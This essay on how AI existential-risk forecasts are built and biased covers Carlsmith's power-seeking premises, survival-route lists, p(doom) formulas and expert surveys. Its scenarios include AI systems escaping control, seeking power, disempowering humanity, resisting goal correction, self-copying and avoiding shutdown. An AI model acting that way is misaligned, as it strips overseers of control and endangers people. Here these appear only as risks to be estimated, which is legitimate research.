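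Someone who reads one long AI scenario is in the same position as the Istanbul group that saw only the version with the invasion of Poland, because they have no estimate for the outcome alone to compare it with. Forecasters who specialise in AI resemble the people Tetlock found most susceptible, who were open-minded experts imagining change in their own field. These similarities are reasons to expect some distortion in AI forecasting, but they don't show how large it is. The laboratory effects may be much smaller, or larger, when people think about a question for months.

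Phadnis (2017) reviewed earlier studies of scenario planning in business and concluded that they did not settle whether scenarios change how managers judge the loosely defined, long-range problems they face in practice. Paul Schoemaker, a leading writer on the method, had called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal". The effects of scenarios are hard to measure when horizons are long and questions are vague, as they also are in AI forecasting.

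Researchers could test AI forecasters directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would randomly divide a few hundred forecasters into three groups and ask about the same outcome, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system by 2040. The first group would estimate the probability of the outcome alone, the second the probability of a detailed story that ends in it, and the third the probability of each of several routes to it, defined so that they can't overlap. If the second group gave a higher probability than the first, that would be a conjunction error. If the third group's probabilities added up to more than the first group's estimate, that would be an unpacking effect. Researchers could then show everyone all three versions and let them revise their answers. If the differences disappeared, asking forecasters to compare the versions would be an easy remedy. If they persisted,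 that would mean published estimates depend partly on how forecasters happened to divide the question.

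## Estimates built premise by premise

Some writers on AI risk already divide a catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. A reader who rejects the total can then see which step to dispute. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will escape human control, take power for themselves and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

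### Six premises and a total of 5%

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, after three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means pursuing goals by making plans based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is fairly accurate about what the system would gain from power over people.

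| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
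| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He doubts the premise about incentives mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any APS system. On the difficulty of building safe systems, he notes that developers don't directly control the objectives a system learns, but they can limit its powers, monitor it and reject versions that misbehave in tests. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering everyone. He expects smaller incidents to warn people first, but he is pessimistic about international cooperation.

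In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the premises. A change in his view of timing can't account for the whole increase, because even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the other five figures would give only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about the later premises, or about catastrophes that don't need all six.

The final probability is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for them, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, while six at 86% each multiply to about 40%, so two people could disagree only moderately about every premise and still reach results that differ by a factor of 40.

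Carlsmith avoids a common bundle by not assuming that one AI comes to dominate the world. His premise about disempowerment covers the combined power-seeking of all the systems involved, so it includes cases where many separate systems together take power.

### Premises inside the first premise

The 65% for the first premise covers all three APS properties and the cost of building such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced capability has a probability of 80%, agentic planning 90% given capability, and strategic awareness 90% given both. The product is about 65%. Someone who gives capability a probability of 65% and is sure that it brings planning and awareness gets the same figure.

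The two people both put the premise at 65%, but they disagree about whether agency follows from capability, so they would react differently to news. Suppose both decide that advanced capability has arrived because AI systems already prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The first raises the premise's probability to 81%, which puts the total risk at 6.4% on Carlsmith's other figures. The second raises it to 100%, which gives 7.9%.

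Part of that question comes up again in the premise about incentives, because Carlsmith's main doubt there is whether planning and strategic awareness are useful enough for developers to want them. A reader who expects capable AI to work mostly as a tool could easily count the same doubt twice, by lowering the probability of both the feasibility premise and the incentives premise.

Carlsmith knew that the number of premises could distort the result. If people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the product. But he warns that compressing an argument into very few premises "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too", because a premise can look like a single claim when it needs several things to be true. Forecasting the conclusion directly carries the same risk.

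As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six. The shorter version also covers a possibility that the longer one omits, which is that developers might build a dangerous system even without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Its 35% is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, whether or not the incentives to build APS systems are strong. The longer version puts this probability at 40% if the incentives are strong, and gives strong incentives an 80% chance. For the average to be 35%, the probability must be 15% if the incentives are not strong. On Carlsmith's figures, including this possibility adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

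For this reason he calls the product a lower bound. He would raise it by a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking AI that doesn't fit all six premises. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the opposite question, how humanity could survive, and gives four main answers. In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

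Cappelen and colleagues consider four routes to survival: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If every route has a 10% chance of working, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%, so the highest of these estimates is 6,561 times the lowest. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, and gives a plateau 10%, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, gets a risk of 21.6%.

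They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a probability between 5% and 25%, and report a risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because there are four routes and 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. A risk of 24% would require a fifth route.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment or oversight must then save it in at least 75% of the remaining cases. They consider that hard to justify. A ban needs every country to give up the benefits of advanced AI even though others might cheat, and oversight has to keep working as each new capability creates another period of danger.

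These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and a small yearly risk can become large over that time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years is 63%. Cappelen and colleagues also count destruction by a terrorist group using AI, which Carlsmith excludes.

The arithmetic is still the same as Carlsmith's. Each of his premises becomes a way to survive if it turns out false, and his appendix includes a version written that way. The survival version changes which claims need a high probability. A cautious person who gives none of Carlsmith's six premises more than 50% gets a risk of at most 1.6%. If the same person gives none of the four survival routes more than 50%, the risk is at least 6.25%.

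The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that Cappelen and colleagues may have missed some ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs with conflicting goals might keep each other in check, much as no single person today can destroy humanity. Adding an "everything else" category doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of futures they haven't thought of. He therefore treats the risk estimated from a list of survival routes as an upper bound, and the risk estimated from an argument for destruction, such as Carlsmith's, as a lower bound. He recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

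In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth route. They doubt that the list overstates the risk by much, just as a list of the usual reasons a friend might miss a party probably includes the real one. The comparison is a little generous, because people have experience of friends missing parties but none of civilisations surviving superhuman AI. Still, the effect of a missing route depends on how likely it is to work. A fifth route with a 10% chance of working lowers the pessimist's 66% to 59%, while one with a 50% chance lowers it to 33%.

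Dung's bounds also depend on the accuracy of the probabilities behind them. An overconfident estimate for oversight can push the "upper bound" below the true risk.

### How the division moves the answer

A third way to divide the question is to list the ways humanity could be destroyed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five pathways to survive, whereas any one of the four routes on the philosophers' list would be enough for survival.

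The table shows the risk of catastrophe under each structure if a forecaster gives every item on the list the same chance of turning out well, conditional on the items before it.

| Chance that each item turns out well | Six premises that must all be true for catastrophe | Four survival routes that must all fail | Five pathways that must all be avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 66% | 99.999% |
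| 50% | 1.6% | 6.25% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 41% |

All three structures are logically sound. But a 90% chance that a survival route works is very optimistic, while a 90% chance of avoiding a pathway to extinction is quite pessimistic, and forecasters who feel fairly safe may write 90% for both. A careful forecaster would give much higher figures in the last column than in the others, but the unpacking effect is a reason to doubt that people adjust far enough.

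The pathways also depend on different factors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against using one formula for every danger that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. A group that uses AI to make a weapon can cause enormous harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy, yet multiplying by autonomy would put the risk from that group near zero.

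### A formula with two routes to disaster

Economists have written down a calculation that multiplies within each route and then adds the routes together. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take their title from the informal name for the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. They use four conditional probabilities:

- p1: "transformative AI", which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a given period
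- p2: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer intervene
- p3: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p4: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances or human understanding change

The formula is:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The last term covers an AI that starts with acceptable goals but goes wrong later. For example, an AI might pursue economic growth exactly as people wanted, then resist any change after the growth began to ruin the climate. If all four probabilities are 50%, an AI with bad goals from the start contributes 12.5% and one that goes wrong later contributes 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A simple chain of premises that required bad initial goals would omit the second case, which is a third of the total risk.

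Growiec and Prettner also choose values that roughly reproduce the public guesses of well-known people, from below 0.01% to above 95%. They warn readers not to attribute the individual values to those people, so the exercise isn't evidence of what anyone believes about each step. It does show that different assumptions can produce similar totals. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of being unable to correct good ones, the risk is 19.5%, almost the same as when every probability is 50%. But the chance that people live with transformative AI and stay in charge is 70% with the first set of values and 25% when every probability is 50%.

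The formula has bundled assumptions of its own. It treats every takeover by an AI with bad goals as the end of humanity's prospects, and every future without a takeover as free of existential risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that leaving out accidents and deliberate misuse makes the total too low. They also expect transformative AI to be highly agentic, and they expect one system to eventually dominate the others because software is easy to copy. A reader who doubts either assumption has to adjust p2, which then combines agency, competition between AIs and human willingness to hand over control.

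### Uncertain inputs and a result of 1.6%

All these calculations use a single number for each step, although the people who supply the numbers are often very unsure of them. A health economist explored the consequences in an entry to an AI essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes control from AI somebody deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying a typical answer for each step put the risk from out-of-control AI at 18.7%.

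The economist then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. In 5,000 runs, about half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results cluster near zero because the probabilities are multiplied, so a high answer can't offset a low one. Four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. If the next answer is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% for the last step leaves it there. Each additional step adds another chance of a very low answer.

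The economist's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it means converting each result to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of results, and converting that back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results is about 9.6%.

An average risk estimate can mislead because it may match nobody's view. A 10% average could come from people who all say 10%, or from a group in which half say almost zero and half say 20%. In the second case, finding out who is right would be very valuable, since severe limits on AI might be justified only if the higher estimate is correct. The economist found that whether people could contain a misaligned AI was a major factor separating high-risk results from low-risk ones, and recommended more research on it.

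But someone who has to act before finding out which kind of world we live in needs the ordinary mean. Suppose the risk is 0.01% in one kind of world and 20% in another, and each is equally likely to be ours. The probability of catastrophe is then about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.5%, which is far too low for pricing insurance. That method is better justified for pooling different people's forecasts of the same event, and it has performed well at that in some tests. The 1.6% is therefore one summary of what the respondents believed, but it isn't the probability of disaster for someone who takes the whole spread of results seriously.

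The random mixing lowered the results too. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps 20% and another gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers together gives close to zero and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer picks between the two respondents separately at every step, the average product is only 2.8%, because most of the combinations are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. When a reader raised this problem, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead. The ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

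### A 2.6% estimate and the objection to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk of AI killing or disempowering everyone through misalignment at 2.6%. Like Cappelen and colleagues, he listed ways to avoid disaster, assuming for each that the earlier ones had failed.

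| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods give them acceptable goals | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger finds even this risk alarming, and separately gives about 8% to other ways AI could be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The book's claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so the comparable figure is slightly higher than 2.6%. Excluding the 10% chance that nobody builds it gives 2.9%.

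Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that the estimate was a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky gave the fallacy its name about ten years ago, and Soares has made similar criticisms. As Harms reports it, Yudkowsky's complaint has three parts:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
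- They overlook other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the stages they multiply aren't necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable.

Suppose all the sweets in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first sweet is blue is one in three, and so is the chance that the first hundred are all blue, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Someone who multiplied by a third for each sweet, without updating on the sweets already drawn, would get a number that is virtually zero.

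The same error can occur in AI forecasts, though they are less clear-cut. The blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing acceptable goals, and gives better methods a 70% chance of doing so if ordinary training fails. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each approach then has a 70% chance overall. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods will work drops to 49%. That change alone raises the 2.6% to 4.4%.

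The blogger knew of the fallacy and answered that he had conditioned each figure on the earlier failures. Harms doubts that he conditioned them enough, partly because he appeals to general uncertainty at every step in the review. Harms illustrates the problem with a calculation that errs in the other direction. Someone might reason that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and give each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. That implies a 63% chance of destruction, although the person has no real knowledge about a year such as 2093.

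Harms also argues that the list leaves out some routes to disaster. One power-seeking AI might threaten humanity with a weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned, and people might gradually lose influence without any takeover. These are fair objections to using 2.6% as the total risk from AI. But the blogger had already counted misuse separately, so the criticism about misuse doesn't apply to his overall view.

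### What both sides accept

Defenders of multiplying the premises' probabilities point out that doing so can't be a fallacy in itself, because the chain rule of probability is a theorem. Carlsmith adds that showing a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some events do require many conditions to hold. A person who refuses to separate those conditions may commit the conjunction fallacy instead.

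Both sides accept that two of the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list are real: treating optional stages as required and failing to update on earlier stages. Neither is a reason to stop dividing questions into parts, and a forecaster who avoids both can multiply the probabilities of as many stages as the argument needs.

They disagree about how often people make these mistakes and whether the resulting estimates are usually too low, and there is little evidence on either question. Geopolitical forecasters often use short chains of conditional steps to correct their tendency to overestimate dramatic events, which suggests that multiplying can improve a forecast. On the other hand, one analysis compared the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who rated one higher also tended to rate the other higher. A general attitude,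 such as distrust of institutions under pressure, may have affected all of a reviewer's answers. But there were only about a dozen reviewers, and a correlation across reviewers doesn't prove that any one of them failed to update.

The preference for middling numbers can also mislead pessimists. Suppose someone argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes more powerful than people, and that developers must prepare correctly for each one at the first attempt. If they have a 95% chance of getting each one right, multiplying gives a 29% chance of getting them all right. If the true chance of overall success were 90%, the average chance for each change would have to be 99.6%. Few people can tell 95% from 99.6% by intuition. And if the same good engineering solves most of the problems together, counting them separately makes the task look much harder than it is.

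Software makes some of these errors easier to find. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* introduces an online tree of AI threats, built by a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users enter their own probability for each pathway and see how much the total moves when they change an assumption. A tool like this can show which inputs matter, but not whether users have updated their probabilities properly from one branch to the next.

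### A checklist for a sound decomposition

1. Write down the exact outcome, the deadline and anything taken for granted. A risk "by 2070" and a risk "if anyone builds it" are different quantities.
2. Try to describe the outcome happening without each stage. If the description is believable, add a separate route for it.
3. Look for the word "and", written or implied, inside each premise. Split the premise unless one part makes the other nearly certain.
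4. Before estimating a stage, suppose that the earlier ones have happened and write a sentence explaining why. Use the explanation when choosing the next number.
5. Define routes so that they can't overlap, or subtract the overlap before adding them.
6. Estimate the same outcome once from its requirements and once from the ways to avoid it. Investigate any large gap instead of averaging it away.
7. Merge several stages into one, estimate the merged stage afresh and compare it with their product.
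8. Replace any 95% with 99% and with 90%. If the conclusion changes, that stage needs evidence, not a round number.
9. When combining several people's views, multiply each person's answers before pooling them, and publish the spread along with the mean.
10. Leave some probability for routes that nobody has listed, both to disaster and to safety, and label it as a guess.

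## Surveys and structured forecasting with experts

Writers who multiply premises mostly supply the probabilities themselves. Surveys collect probabilities from hundreds or thousands of people, and researchers can give different people different versions of a question to measure how much the wording affects the answers. In the largest survey of AI researchers, two ways of asking when machines could do all human work produced dates 69 years apart.

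### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 1,714 of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 included the same two questions.

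| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, explain the 69-year gap by writing that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If they are right, the gap is a rough estimate of how long the economy takes to adopt a technology that already works.

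The questionnaire contradicts this reading. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the second defined full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any job. Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues list the gap as a framing effect, which fits the questionnaire better.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the first included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference looks like the more promising explanation. Thinking of particular jobs that machines might struggle with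 makes it easier to imagine that some work has not yet been automated, much as spelling out the alternatives to an event lowers the probability people assign to it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested two possible misreadings. Respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they may have read adoption into the second question despite the instruction. In the second case, Sarma and colleagues would be wrong about the question but right about how respondents answered it. Neither misreading fits the other results very well. The jobs that respondents most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, which involve little physical work. And the gap grew by 29 years between 2016 and 2022, then shrank by 35 years in the next survey, which would be strange if researchers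 had a settled view of how long adoption takes.

Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation, which makes the later date look like the outlier.

The gap is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but it is not a reliable measure of how long deployment takes. Researchers could find the cause of the gap by asking the second question with and without the list of jobs, and by adding a version that explicitly asks about adoption.

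The format of the question made a large difference even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The 50% date was 34 years away with the first format and 17 years away with the second.

One part of the survey did separate features that many scenarios combine, by asking respondents what would happen after machines could do every task. The median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes a few months. Most respondents thought such a quick jump was possible but unlikely.

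These answers are now old. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but by 2026 OpenAI's models were settling dozens of open research problems. The 2023 wave was still the most recent large survey of its kind when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. Since 2023, AI Impacts, which ran it, has published a reanalysis of the answers and a guide to the method, but no newer wave.

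### Finding questions that would change a forecast

Even a well-worded survey question may have little bearing on what people disagree about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find more useful questions, using the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as their example. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

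The method has four steps:

1. *Interviews.* The researchers interviewed 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk, and three "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it substantially. An event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though this could be the chance given an earlier event in the same tree.
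2. *Question writing.* The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes or no.
3. *Conditional forecasts.* Eight superforecasters estimated how likely a yes was for each question, and what probability they would give to extinction after a yes and after a no.
4. *Scoring.* The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate.

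An event that would change someone's mind completely scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. A standard way to express this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability p it is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. With U for extinction and C for a yes to the question, the value of information is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

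VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

Dividing the result by H(P(U)) gives the share of the maximum, where 100% means that the answer would settle whether extinction happens.

For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 10%. She gives a certain warning sign a 20% chance of appearing, and would move to 30% if it appeared and 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Her uncertainty is 0.469 bits now and would average 0.405 bits once she knew whether the sign had appeared, so the answer would reduce her uncertainty by an average of 0.064 bits, or about 14%. A more dramatic event that would move her to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would give an average reduction of about 2%.

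McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions.

| Question | Origin | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
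| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

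The low score for parity with human intelligence is surprising because many scenarios treat that milestone as decisive. Perhaps these superforecasters don't think capability alone makes AI dangerous. They may also have been nearly sure that AI would reach parity, so learning that it had would give them little new information.

The second question in the table bundles several outcomes. Its answer is yes if AI systems in a country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or restrict people's movement, internet access or choice of housing and jobs in specified ways. A forecaster who learns only that the answer was yes won't know whether a bank's software malfunctioned for a year or an election failed, and might want to update differently in the two cases.

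The ninefold difference is between small numbers, since even the best question gave only about 6% of what a forecaster would learn from knowing the outcome. The comparison also somewhat favours the interviews, because the platforms choose questions that interest people and don't look for ones that bear on extinction.

The small sample is a bigger problem. The eight people who supplied the scores made difficult conditional forecasts very quickly, and one unusual forecaster can shift an average of eight a good deal. All the experts in the study were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the groups valued different questions because of their professions, their forecasting skill or their views on risk. The scores also record what people expect to think after an event. The researchers hope to check in 2030 whether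 the forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with one or two questions from each. Language models might do some of the forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional forecasts first among the open challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to test because a forecast that begins "if X happens" can be scored only if X happens. Of 100 such forecasts whose conditions are independent and each have a 10% chance of being met, about 90 would never be scored.

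### Why more evidence may not close the gap

The answer to a question can be very informative for one person without helping to settle an argument. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute calls an adversarial collaboration, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

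At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many of the participants who had changed their minds didn't attribute the change to the discussions.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

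A numerical example helps explain why a good crux can do so little. The figures here are made up:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding dangerous abilities | 60% | 10% | |
| Risk estimate now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 26% | 0.55% | 25.45 points |
| Risk estimate after a no | 11% | 0.05% | 10.95 points |

After a yes, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold but stays below 1%, and the gap in percentage points grows. The gap nearly halves after a no, because the concerned forecaster had expected a yes. Each forecaster's current estimate already averages the two possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each is, so neither expects their own estimate to change on average. They can expect to come closer only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. The remaining gap comes from their different views of what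 would follow from the same observation.

Readers also can't add up the effects of several cruxes. An AI that seeks power in one test is more likely to do so in others, so ten cruxes that each close 5% of the gap would probably close much less than half of it together. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask participants how the cruxes were correlated, so it can't say how participants would react to a combination of answers.

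The disagreement was not about whether powerful AI will exist. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about four things that many scenarios attach to that capability:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond human level in every relevant field
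- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The sceptics accept the premise and reject the conclusion, which will baffle someone who assumes that the first three come with capability. They agreed that AI will eventually replace people as the main force that determines the future, but their median date was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Such outcomes include large falls in population or in people's reported well-being, so the category is much wider than existential catastrophe by 2100.

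The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

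A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described that last difference another way. The concerned group's summary of its own position began with the point that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. Carlsmith's premises divide the question into steps to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues divide it into routes to survival. If the two groups were split in the same way, each could think the other's story has too many steps. The omission also casts some doubt on the institute's conclusion that the two sides understood each other well.

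Comparing forecasters' short-run accuracy may not help much to settle their long-run disagreements. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to.

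### Beliefs that come in packages

Experts may hold bundled views too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

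These beliefs don't have to go together. A person could expect AI to remain a tool and still fear catastrophe, because a government or terrorist group might use it to cause one. Another could expect AI to have goals but think that people will be able to switch it off. If few experts hold such mixed views, averaging all the experts' answers won't give much information about mixed futures.

The clusters may be looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 10% of the people he contacted responded, and only around ten of the 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Field suggests that better communication should start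 there, but the survey can't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worried or worried people seek out the arguments.

### A panel with repeated surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, researchers can see how individuals change their minds. The panel's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts adopted the average view, their forecast would still be very uncertain.

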